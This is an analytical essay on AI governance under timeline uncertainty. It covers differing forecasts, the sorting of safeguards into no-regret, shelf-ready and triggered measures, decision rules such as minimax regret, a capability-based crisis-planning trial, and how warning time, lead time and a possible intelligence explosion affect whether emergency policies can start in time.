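# Preparing AI safeguards and emergency policies when the arrival date of dangerous capabilities is unknown

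## Why the arrival date cannot be the basis of the plan

AI safeguards are measures that keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some are built into a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Others are external, such as locks on the computers that store the model, tests before release, and laws requiring companies to run those tests. Emergency policies are the powers and plans a government or developer would use when ordinary safeguards fail. Nearly all of this takes time to put in place. An agency may need months to hire people who can test a model, and a legislature may need years to pass a bill. Nobody knows when the capabilities that would make this work urgent will arrive. Forecasts range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

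The usual way to mark an arrival is a *dangerous-capability threshold*, a stated level of AI ability at which stronger safeguards are supposed to apply. A cyber threshold might be the ability to find unknown flaws in well-defended software and turn them into working attacks without human help. A biology threshold might be the ability to give someone with basic laboratory training real help in making a biological weapon. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that security policy should depend mainly on what a model demonstrably can do, and that testing has to happen before release. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a worry from the day it exists, even if it has not been released.

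Dangerous cyber and biological capabilities may arrive at different times, so even a perfect forecast would need a separate date for each. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that the Mythos Preview model had already "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape", that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might not be far behind.

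### How far apart the forecasts are

Most published forecasts concern broader milestones than either of those examples. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave dates for the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median, the date he considered it equally likely to arrive before or after, was mid-2028, and Lifland's was mid-2030. Three months earlier, their medians had been late 2029 and early 2032.

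The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of specialists and experienced forecasters in April and May 2026, and their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050. Lee (2026) compares definitions in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The panel's AGI must outperform top-decile professionals across non-physical work and cost no more than five times as much as a person. An AI company could have an automated coder years before any system met that definition. Lee also notes that the annual *State of AI Report* predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it, so nobody will be able to score the prediction at the end of that year.

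The dates also rest on different assumptions. The 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The AI Futures forecasters decided in August to assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says they had not been clear about this before. The gap of roughly twenty years between mid-2028 or mid-2030 and 2050 therefore reflects different questions as well as different opinions, and nobody can tell how much of it comes from each.

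Definitions explain only part of the spread. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, reach very different conclusions. They also report that the wording of a question strongly affects the answers. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Different framings of a single definition could move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

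### What has changed since October 2026

The early end of the forecast range has moved closer. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, estimated that AGI was five to ten years away. By October 2026, he was talking about 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

A larger shift followed in November, after METR, an independent organisation that measures AI capabilities, spent eleven weeks studying research inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company had made about two years of progress, by historical standards, in one year. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up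 to AI, though human researchers still direct the work.

Five days later, the AI Futures team changed its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. This is a harder milestone than the automated coder, since a company would have to prefer AI alone to the world's best human research team working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds of reaching it before 2029. Seven months after the April update, the group expected the harder milestone sooner than it had previously expected the easier one. Even on the most aggressive settings, its own model had put the chance of such a large AI-driven acceleration by November at under 4%.

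METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside look at an AI company's internal progress so far, but it covers only one company. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and even the people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. The forecasters published quickly and warned of possible errors in their modelling, though they thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusion.

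Naam argues the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of real tasks that AI completes there. Real work is messier than a benchmark, where a computer can mark each answer right or wrong. By his figures, AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than the popular charts imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI finishes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. He writes that he uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released data of the same quality. The two camps are largely looking at different companies, and outsiders cannot combine the evidence.

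Forecasters' track records don't settle the arrival date either. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI specialists had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. These results are a fair reason to distrust the later dates in the forecast range, but they can't be used to determine whether the next milestone is two years away or ten.

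### Planning without a date

Planning specialists call this situation *deep uncertainty* because experts cannot agree on the probabilities, and a plan therefore cannot rest on one forecast. With an ordinary risk such as house fires, an insurer can set premiums from long records of how many houses burn each year, even though it cannot predict which ones will. AGI has never arrived, so forecasters have no such record and cannot check their forecasts against an actual arrival date. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past AI predictions in which the experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed. They rate specific dates as a weak signal and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates as a strong one. That seems right, since the trend is a reason to prepare quickly but no specific date is reliable enough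 to plan around.

The familiar "predict, then act" approach produces a plan that suits the most likely future but may be bad for others. An official who relied on the 2050 median might leave hiring AI testers to a successor, while one who relied on the November forecast might impose drastic limits this winter. Either plan would be bad if the other forecast proved right. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a reply to the November forecasts, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that, or if it assumes 2027 and has no fallback in case events take longer.

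The alternative is called "monitor and adapt". Planners start with steps that make sense across many futures, decide in advance what to watch, and prepare the next steps so that they are ready when the evidence changes. Forecasts are still useful in this approach. Defence planners plan for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat short AI timelines the same way, as one of several contingencies that deserve a prepared response. They suggest rethinking plans when specific events occur, such as AI completing multi-week software projects on its own.

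Monitoring can also fail because people may not recognise the event they are watching for. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research, and in August 2026 it published a report on the risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If two informed parties can disagree about a crossing months afterwards, a plan that depends on everyone agreeing that the moment has come may take effect too late. Sarma and colleagues add that AI has passed several milestones that once would have seemed remarkable, such as professional examinations, and that none of these by itself changed policy very much.

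### From "no regret" to the fire engine

If the date is unknown, the obvious first steps are measures that don't depend on it. Climate planners came to this conclusion long before people in AI policy did, and called such measures "no regret". For example, a city that doesn't know how much its rainfall will drop can still mend its leaking water pipes, because the repair saves water in both wet and dry decades. People in AI policy now use the phrase in much the same sense. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* asks which "no regret" investments would benefit societies whether or not a new risk materialises.

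Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI 405* in March 2025 that he had so far argued only for measures that help on both short and long timelines: outside organisations that measure and evaluate AI, better government monitoring of the economy, investment in chip factories and electricity, and stronger security at the leading AI developers (Clark, 2025). He thought all of these would be useful if powerful AI came in 2030, 2035 or 2040, but "almost certainly not" enough if it came in late 2026 or 2027.

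Clark worried that a government or company may regret the stronger measures that short timelines seem to call for if those timelines prove wrong. Extreme security would make laboratory staff miserable and slow their work, and the laboratories might later drop it altogether. Compulsory testing before release would add friction and invite a political backlash like the one he had seen over California's bill SB 1047. Highly visible public demonstrations of misuse could persuade policymakers, but they would be harder to alarm the next time if the danger did not appear, and a demonstration might also inspire someone to misuse AI. Clark called for more open discussion but did not offer a formula for choosing.

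His list deserves some suspicion. The dates he tested it against all have powerful AI arriving by 2040, and a measure that is worthwhile for all of those dates could still be a waste if powerful AI never arrives. The list also includes chip factories and power stations, which an AI company wants anyway. And he calls security a sensible investment at one level and a regrettable one at a higher level, so whether a measure is "no regret" depends on how much of it is done. But his main worry is still valid. The steps that everyone can agree on may be too weak for the futures that frighten people most.

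An office building illustrates the remaining terms. Replacing its old wiring is a *no-regret measure*, one worth taking whether the danger comes soon, late or never, because new wiring also stops the power cuts. A fire drill is a *low-regret measure*, because it takes half an hour of everyone's time even if there is never a fire, but saves lives if there is. The evacuation plan in the manager's drawer is a *shelf-ready policy*, meaning a law, agreement, power or plan prepared in advance and held until a stated event occurs. The smoke alarm going off is the *trigger*, the observable event or finding that puts a prepared measure into effect.

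Once the alarm sounds, two lengths of time matter. *Warning time* runs from the first usable sign of the danger to the harm it could cause, which here is the minutes before smoke fills the stairs. *Lead time* runs from the decision to use a measure until the measure works. People who have practised can get out in a few minutes, which is within the warning time. But a town that has no fire engine can't get one in time, because building the vehicle and training a crew takes far longer than a fire burns. The town has to decide to buy the engine before there is any smoke, even though the engine costs vastly more than the drill and may not be needed for years.

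Much of the argument about timelines in AI policy is about which measures take little enough money and effort to do now, and which must start early because they take longer to prepare than any warning is likely to allow. Policymakers can work out both without knowing the year in which a capability will arrive.

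## Sorting measures by what they cost if the capability comes late or never

A government with a long list of AI proposals can sort them into three groups. Some it should do now. Others it should prepare and hold until a trigger calls for them. The rest it should leave, at least until the facts change. Four questions decide where a proposal goes:

1. What does it cost if the capability never arrives? The answer includes staff time, products that never reach the market and any freedom that people or companies give up, as well as money.
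2. What is its lead time? A measure that takes years to work can't wait for a warning that comes months ahead.
3. Is it reversible? A minister can lift an order in a day, but a company that stopped work for a year may never regain its lead over a rival.
4. Does it still work after diffusion? *Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from its first developer to many others, through rival models, theft or published weights (the trained parameters that make up a model). An order to one company achieves little once a thousand strangers have copies.

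A measure goes in "do now" if it costs little should the capability never arrive, or if its other benefits justify its cost. For an expensive measure, it helps to separate preparation from use, because preparation often takes much longer and costs much less. Lawyers might need a year to write an order that closes a data centre, at very little cost, while carrying it out might take an afternoon and be very expensive. If the prepared measure could start within the warning time, it goes in "prepare and hold". If it stops working once the capability has spread, it has to start before then, which may be well before anyone suffers harm.

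Some expensive measures would start too late if held in reserve, even with all the preparation done, so a government has to fund them now or not at all. Reversibility matters most in this decision. A government can reasonably fund a reversible measure on weaker evidence, because it can stop if the danger recedes.

### Six measures sorted

The table applies the questions to six measures. A testing agreement lets government specialists examine a developer's models before release. Weight security keeps thieves from copying a model. A licensing regime would require a company to get government permission before training or releasing a powerful model. The entries are rough judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see whether the measure moves to a different group.

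| Measure | Cost if the capability never arrives | Lead time | Reversible? | Works after diffusion? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Low: some investigations and lawsuits | Months or years to pass, then time for staff to trust it | Yes, by repeal | Partly: it covers employees, not strangers with copies | Do now |
| Drafted shutdown law | Low while it stays a draft | Months to draft, perhaps weeks to pass | Yes | Poorly: it can close a company's servers but not reach every copy | Prepare and hold |
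| Testing agreement | Low: negotiators' time and some secure equipment | Months | Yes, either side can leave | Partly: tests still show defenders what to fix | Prepare and hold: sign now, test when a model calls for it |
| Weight security | Moderate, rising steeply with the level of protection | Months for the basics, years to keep out a hostile state | Mostly, though the money has gone | Not for a leaked model, but yes for the next one | Do now, at the basic level |
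| Development pause | Very high: lost products, lost research and lost ground | Days at one company, years for a pause that rival countries can verify | Partly: a rival may keep its new lead | Poorly: too many developers would have to stop | Prepare and hold |
| Licensing regime | High: harmless developers pay too | Years | With difficulty, once an agency and its licence holders depend on it | Partly: it covers new models from licensed companies | Leave for now |

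Whistleblower protection has support from people who disagree about when powerful AI will arrive. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, three of the people behind *AI 2027* wrote jointly with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did. The *AI 2027* writers' median dates for AI that matches top humans at virtually everything were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another fifty years. Both groups wanted stronger whistleblower protection, independent audits of AI developers and more technical expertise in government, and they called such actions sensible "in any possible future world". This is a better test than the one Clark's list passed, because his dates all had powerful AI arriving by 2040. But the article doesn't estimate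 what these measures would cost, so although it is evidence that they are useful, it doesn't show that they are cheap.

The pause and the shutdown law show why it helps to separate preparing a measure from using it. A government can decide now who may order a pause, and how outsiders would check that a company had obeyed, without stopping anyone's work.

Licensing is hard to place because it is too burdensome to adopt casually but takes too long to set up to be held in reserve. Someone who expects the capability in two years should doubt that a new agency would be ready. The case for starting today is strongest for someone who is fairly confident that the capability will arrive in five to ten years. A government without that confidence can still adopt parts of the regime separately. A register of the largest developers and a staff able to judge their models are both useful without a licence,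 and the government can draft a statute now and hold it until it is needed.

### How much to pay for a danger that may not come

The four questions don't settle how much a government should spend today to guard against a danger that may never arrive. The standard answer is to choose the option with the highest *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a government can build a laboratory for testing AI models for £10 million. If the dangerous capability arrives soon, the country will suffer £100 million of damage without the laboratory and £20 million with it. These figures are invented to make the rules easy to compare.

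| | Capability arrives soon | Capability never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Build the laboratory | Loss £30m, regret £0 | Loss £10m, regret £10m |
| Don't build it | Loss £100m, regret £70m | Loss £0, regret £0 |

If *p* is the probability that the capability arrives soon, the average loss in millions is 10 + 20*p* with the laboratory and 100*p* without it, so building the laboratory is better whenever *p* is above one in eight. Forecasters who can't agree on a probability may still agree that it is above one in eight, which is enough for the expected-value rule to give a clear answer. The rule gives no clear answer if some of their estimates are above one in eight and others are below it.

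The table also shows *regret*, the gap between an option's outcome and the best option's outcome in the same future. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) writes the regret of action *c* in state of the world *s* as max *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*), where *w* measures welfare and the maximum is taken over every available action *d*. The *minimax-regret* rule selects the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest possible regret is £10 million for building the laboratory and £70 million for not building it, so the rule selects building. If the laboratory cost £60 million, the largest regrets would be £60 million for building and £20 million for not building, and the rule would select not building.

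This rule's main attraction under deep uncertainty is that it doesn't require a probability. But in a choice as simple as this one, a planner who uses it is acting as if the capability had a 50% chance of arriving, because it always gives the same answer as the expected-value rule with that probability. Under both rules, the laboratory is worth building if it costs less than half the damage it prevents. The rule is also very sensitive to the worst future on the list. If that list includes a future with £10 billion of damage, four-fifths of which the laboratory would prevent, the rule justifies spending up to £4 billion, however far-fetched that future is.

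Climate economists have found a way to combine the two rules. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) considers 100 models of how the climate and the economy might interact. It averages over the uncertain numbers within each model, then ranks policies by their largest regret across all the models, without guessing which one is true. This approach favours faster cuts in emissions. AI planners could similarly use probabilities where they have decent evidence, such as how often a security system fails, and regret where they have none.

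### Acceptable results in many futures

*Robust Decision Making*, a method from the American research organisation RAND, is used to find a plan that does reasonably well in many futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents it as an alternative to "predict, then act" planning. Analysts use a computer to test each of a few candidate plans in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for what the failures have in common, then change the plan or add a warning sign to watch for, and test it again.

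In an early example, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology and a combination of the two across 1,611 possible futures, and measured each policy's regret in each. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) recount in *Tough enough?* that the combination could beat the tax alone when buyers had varied preferences and when clean technology either became cheaper at scale or needed early users to show others how well it worked. Robalino and Lempert also mapped how likely severe climate damage and these market effects had to be before the combination became the better choice. Officials who disagreed about the probabilities could find their views on the map and see whether the disagreement changed the decision.

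The same exercise would be useful for AI. Whistleblower protection would probably do fairly well in nearly every future. A licensing regime would do badly if the capability never came, or if it came before the agency opened. A planner could look for a version that does badly in fewer futures, such as a licence requirement that lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it.

The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that the method avoids relying on probabilities as fully as its users claim. A robust plan has small regret in a wide range of futures, but they found no account of how small the regret must be, so the user has to decide. Saying that a plan works in "most" futures also requires counting futures, and a simple count treats them all as equally likely. They find that objection hard to evade. The method also has no long-run track record, because the policies it has shaped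 are too recent.

They do give a reason for asking for acceptable results instead of the best ones. Each future can be treated as a voter. If 60% of voters prefer a tax with a subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone, the combination wins. Adding a second combination with a slightly larger subsidy may split the 60% evenly, so that the tax alone wins with 40%. Letting voters approve every option they find acceptable avoids this. A planner comparing two similar security programmes with a completely different policy would have the same problem if they counted only the futures in which each option ranks first.

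I would use the method mainly to find out how a plan fails, since that result doesn't depend on how anyone counts the futures.

### A trial on AI crises

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to the powers a government might need in an AI emergency. Its aim is to avoid preparing too narrowly. For example, influenza topped Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. In the United States, 12 of 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of what the country needed.

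Their scenarios cover four dangers: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To keep the scenarios varied, the team used six axes, each with two settings:

- concentration: whether few or many actors have the capability;
- harm type: whether the harm is tangible or intangible;
- self-improvement: whether AI has begun improving itself repeatedly;
- autonomy: whether the AI acts alone or needs human approval;
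- intent: whether somebody wants the outcome;
- legitimacy: whether the actor has authority to use the capability that way.

Each danger gets three of these axes, each with two settings, which makes eight combinations. Loss of control uses concentration, harm type and self-improvement. Power concentration uses intent, legitimacy and autonomy. The biological scenarios use intent, legitimacy and concentration, and the cyber scenarios use intent, concentration and autonomy. When several scenarios fit one combination, the team chose the most severe. The paper gives the number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

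The team then listed 65 things a government might need to be able to do, each pairing an action with a target. For example, "contain × deployment" means cutting off an AI system that is already in use. For each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates: whether the scenario creates a need for the ability (*A*, for applicable), whether a competent government could improvise it in time without special preparation (*D*, for deployable), and whether the response would fail without it (*N*, for necessary). The rater also scores effectiveness (*E*) from 1 (negligible) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis), and externalities (*X*) from 1 (only financial and operational costs) to 3 (severe harm, such as damage that lasts for years after the government ends the measure). Each scenario also has a severity (*S*), where 3 means a threat to humanity's existence.

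A decision rule is a test that an ability passes or fails in each scenario. The ability's score is the share of scenarios in which it passes.

| Rule | An ability passes in a scenario if | Formal test |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | it meets a need, helps at least partly and avoids severe side effects | *A* = 1, *E* ≥ 2, *X* ≤ 2 |
| Decisive-only | it changes the course of the crisis and avoids severe side effects | *E* = 3, *X* ≤ 2 |
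| Do-no-harm | it helps at least partly and costs only money and effort | *E* ≥ 2, *X* = 1 |
| Load-bearing | it helps at least partly and has no substitute | *N* = 1, *E* ≥ 2 |
| Worst-case | it passes the load-bearing test in an existential scenario | *N* = 1, *E* ≥ 2, *S* = 3 |

Coordination, meaning mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries, scored highest under nearly all the rules. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which containing a deployed system scored highest at 0.32 and mobilisation scored 0.04, or about nine of the 28 scenarios compared with one. Coordination helps a little in almost every scenario, while containment is the right response in fewer scenarios but can end the crisis.

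The trial is also relevant to lead time, because a government could reliably improvise only one of the 13 rated abilities. The shortfall between what a response needed and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for power concentration. It was smaller for biology (38%) and cyber (36%), where existing agencies can already do some of the work. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities were indispensable, so a government with most of them might still fail.

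Those numbers are weak evidence. The team rated only 13 of the 65 abilities, each at most twice, and the raters were the researchers themselves. Mengesha and colleagues call the ratings underpowered and say they consider the ranking tentative. They also acknowledge that another team would have chosen different scenarios, and that the choice of scenarios determines the result because every scenario has equal weight.

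Their "no-regret" is also a weaker standard than it sounds. Every scenario in the set is a crisis, so the trial can't test whether an ability is worth having if no crisis comes. The rule doesn't count financial cost either, so an ability that cost billions would pass if it helped and had no severe side effects. The trial is better evidence about which abilities suit many kinds of emergency, and its main result on that question is plausible. That result fits the sorting above fairly well, since coordination is mostly cheap enough to begin now, while containment needs preparation and then a trigger.

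### Preparing for early and late arrival together

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that a government that prepared only for emergencies in the next two years would neglect work that takes ten years. His median date for AI that transforms the world is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks everyone should hold a similarly broad view because experts have disagreed for so long.

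Ord warns against two mistakes. The first is to use uncertainty as an excuse to believe whichever date is most convenient. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't act as if it won't. The second is to wait for experts to agree, because they probably won't until the events are under way, when only blunt responses remain. Ord also cites an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo of when AI will match top human experts at nearly all mental work. The most likely US presidential term had only a 35% chance, so even the best single guess would probably be wrong.

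Ord therefore recommends a portfolio of work that covers both early and late arrival. Governments should give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, because that is when they will be least prepared. But some people should also do work that takes years to produce results, such as training students or founding a research field. His example is a book, which takes about five years to have much influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book keeps roughly 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. The portfolio is shared among everyone working on the problem, so no one has to prepare for every possibility alone. Ord suspects that the world does too little for early arrival, and that people already working on AI risk may do too little for late arrival.

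The 80% depends on Ord's one-in-five estimate. Someone who took the November forecasts seriously and put the chance at 70% would keep only 30% of the book's value. Work aimed at early arrival also tends to remain useful later, whereas a research field that matures in 2035 can't help in 2027. Ord also notes that work done now may count for more because so few people are doing it. These are reasons to give more weight to early arrival, but none of them justifies dropping the slow projects.

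Officials should also prepare the measures they hold in reserve so that they still work if the capability arrives late. Ord expects that the leading companies, the technology and the political order may be different by 2035. A shutdown law that names today's companies, or defines a dangerous model by today's training methods, could be useless by then. Its drafters should describe the danger in more general terms and set a date for revising the law.

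### Whether any measure is truly "no regret"

One objection to this scheme is that hardly any measures are strictly no-regret, because each uses staff, money or political attention that could have gone elsewhere. This is correct under the formal definition of regret, which requires that no other option would have done better in any future. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* calls situations with a best decision rule "rare and uninteresting". If the dangerous capability never arrives, the £10 million for the testing laboratory would probably have done more good in a hospital.

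Money may be easier to find than skilled staff or political attention. If a government has ten people who can test AI models and assigns three of them to write a shutdown plan, it loses almost a third of its testing capacity until they finish. Political attention is even scarcer. A legislature may take up AI only once in a session, so a modest bill can take the place of a stronger one. A bitter fight over one bill, like the SB 1047 fight that worried Clark, can also make the next bill harder to pass. Even whistleblower protection can therefore be a poor choice if it displaces something more urgent.

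The objection doesn't rule out *low-regret* measures, because their cost only has to be small compared with what they could save. But it does change how officials should count that cost. They should ask what the same people would otherwise be doing, and compare measures that need the same staff or the same place on the legislative calendar. They should also add up the costs of all the measures, since fifty small costs may make a large total.

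Some preparation passes this harder test because the same people would otherwise have to do the work later, at a worse moment. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis and checking which contacts with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators already exist. They describe both steps as "relatively budget-neutral", although both take up senior officials' time. Officials can spare that time much more easily in a quiet month than in the first week of an emergency. Mengesha and colleagues also cite Chatham House research on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, which found that governments built their response networks during those crises rather than beforehand. Sarma and colleagues add that planning for the harder scenarios often yields tools that work in the milder ones too, so the effort may be useful even if the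 worst never happens.

The objection does mean that the "do now" measures should not be taken in order of cost, cheapest first. A minister who can pass only one AI bill this year should usually choose a valuable measure with a long lead time over a cheaper one that could still start after a warning.

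## Working out whether a measure can start in time

A minister who wants to leave a measure until after a warning needs to know whether it could still work before the harm occurs. That depends on the warning time (*W*), the lead time (*L*) and the *decision delay* (*D*), which runs from the first usable sign until somebody with authority decides to act. Officials spend the delay checking the sign, arguing about what it means and waiting for a meeting. A triggered measure works only if

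*W* ≥ *D* + *L*

Suppose a test in January shows that a new model can break into the control systems of power stations, and criminals get a similar model in July. The warning time is six months. If ministers take one month to decide and the power companies then need four months to fix their systems, the fix is ready a month early. If ministers take three months, it is a month late.

Nobody knows *W* beforehand, so the value of a measure held in reserve depends on the probability that *W* will be at least *D* + *L*. Estimating that probability differs from forecasting when the capability will arrive. A planner could have no idea whether the capability is two or twenty years away and still judge that a warning would probably last less than a year. Governments can also shorten *D* and *L* in advance, but they can do little about the arrival date.

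Mengesha and colleagues point out that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. Officials who wait for a danger to enter the assessment before preparing therefore have at most two years' notice, which is too little for a measure that takes three years.

### A worked example

Imagine a safeguard that would prevent £100 million of harm if it were working in time. All the figures here are invented, and later amounts are in millions of pounds. The government has three options:

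- **Build now.** This costs 10 at once and 3 a year until the capability arrives. The safeguard is always ready.
- **Prepare a shelf version.** The government pays 1 for designs, contracts and legal drafts, then 0.5 a year to keep them up to date. The lead time is 2 months.
- **Start from nothing.** The government spends nothing until the warning. The lead time is 12 months.

The decision delay is one month for both options that wait for a warning. The government doesn't know whether the capability's yearly arrival rate is 20%, which means an average wait of five years, or 2%, which means an average wait of fifty.

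Warning times follow an exponential distribution with a mean (*m*) of 6 months. In this distribution short warnings are common and a few are very long, so half of them last less than about 4.2 months. The chance of being on time is

*P* = *e*^(−(*D* + *L*)/*m*)

This gives *e*^(−3/6), or 61%, for the shelf version and *e*^(−13/6), or 11%, for starting from nothing. The shelf version would be late 39% of the time, even though its three months is only half the six-month average.

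Money also has to be discounted, because a pound today is worth more than a pound in ten years. With a yearly arrival rate λ and a discount rate *r* of 5%, a benefit of 1 at the moment of arrival is worth λ/(λ + *r*) today. A payment of 1 a year until arrival costs 1/(λ + *r*) today. If *H* is the harm avoided, *F* the immediate cost and *c* the yearly cost, an option's net value is

*V* = *P* × *H* × λ/(λ + *r*) − *F* − *c*/(λ + *r*)

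For the shelf version at the 20% rate, this is 0.61 × 100 × 0.8 − 1 − 0.5 × 4, or about 46.

| Option | Chance of being on time | Net value at 20% a year | Net value at 2% a year | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100% | 58 | −24 | 33 |
| Shelf version | 61% | 46 | 9 | 12 |
| Start from nothing | 11% | 9 | 3 | 49 |

Building now is the best option if the capability comes early, but it loses money if the government has to maintain the safeguard for decades. The shelf version's largest regret, meaning its largest shortfall from the best option in the same future, is only 12. This is lower than any other option's, so the minimax-regret rule selects the shelf version.

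The result depends heavily on how long warnings last. If they average 2 months instead of 6, the shelf version is on time in only 22% of cases. The largest regrets become 24 for building now, 43 for the shelf version and 58 for starting from nothing, so building now is the best choice under the rule. The best choice changes when the average warning is about 3.4 months. A planner needs only good reason to think the average is well above or well below 3.4 months, not an exact figure.

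With six-month warnings, two extra months of argument would cut the shelf version's chance of starting in time from 61% to 43%. At the high arrival rate, that delay would mean a loss of 14, while all the version's preparation costs only 3. Agreeing beforehand who decides, and on what evidence, may therefore be worth more than improving the drafts.

The example leaves out the cost of activating the measure. Suppose the government had to pay another 9 to activate the shelf version and 10 to build from nothing, even when the result came too late. The shelf version's largest regret would rise from 12 to 20, which would still be the lowest of any option.

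False alarms could do more damage. If one occurred every five years and each caused a loss of 5, the shelf version's value would fall by 4 at the high arrival rate and by 14 at the low one, where its gain of 9 would become a loss of 5. False alarms do the most damage if the capability comes late, because the government then has many more years in which to respond to them.

The formula omits several other factors that could change the answer. The case for building now is stronger if the danger may give no usable sign, or if the finished safeguard would have everyday uses. It is weaker if a safeguard built today might be obsolete by the time the capability arrives. A late measure also has no value in the formula, though it might still prevent some of the harm.

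The most worrying simplification is the assumption that warnings last equally long in both futures. Rapid AI progress would probably bring an early arrival and short warnings. If warnings averaged 2 months at the high arrival rate and 6 months at the low one, the largest regret would be 33 for building now and 43 for the shelf version. Building now would then be the better choice, because the shelf version would fail most often in the future where the government needed it soonest.

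### Why warnings may get shorter

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) gives a reason to expect this combination. Its writers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The paper defines an *intelligence explosion* as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. AI systems would do more of the research that produces their successors, and each new generation would add to the automated research workforce.

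Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on the *returns to research effort*. Research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. Progress accelerates if the returns are above 1, because the automated workforce then grows quickly enough to outweigh this difficulty, and slows if they are below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the returns stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

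In the worked example, cutting warning time tenfold would reduce the average from six months to about 18 days. The shelf version needs three months, so its chance of being on time would fall below 1%. Even if AI also cut the lead time tenfold, the chance would be only about 14%, because the one-month decision delay would remain.

AI would shorten some lead times more than others. Chan and colleagues think cyber defences might keep pace with cyberattacks because both are largely digital. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. Legal and institutional safeguards can also take years. Chan and colleagues recommend finding safe ways to use AI in government policy work, so that institutions can respond faster, and writing emergency plans in advance.

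The forecast is very uncertain. The estimates of research returns come from limited data and simplified models. Shortages of computing power and tasks that AI does badly could slow research, and a large training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed, and say that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion. AI might also surpass people in a few narrow fields long before it does so generally, which would leave more time to respond.

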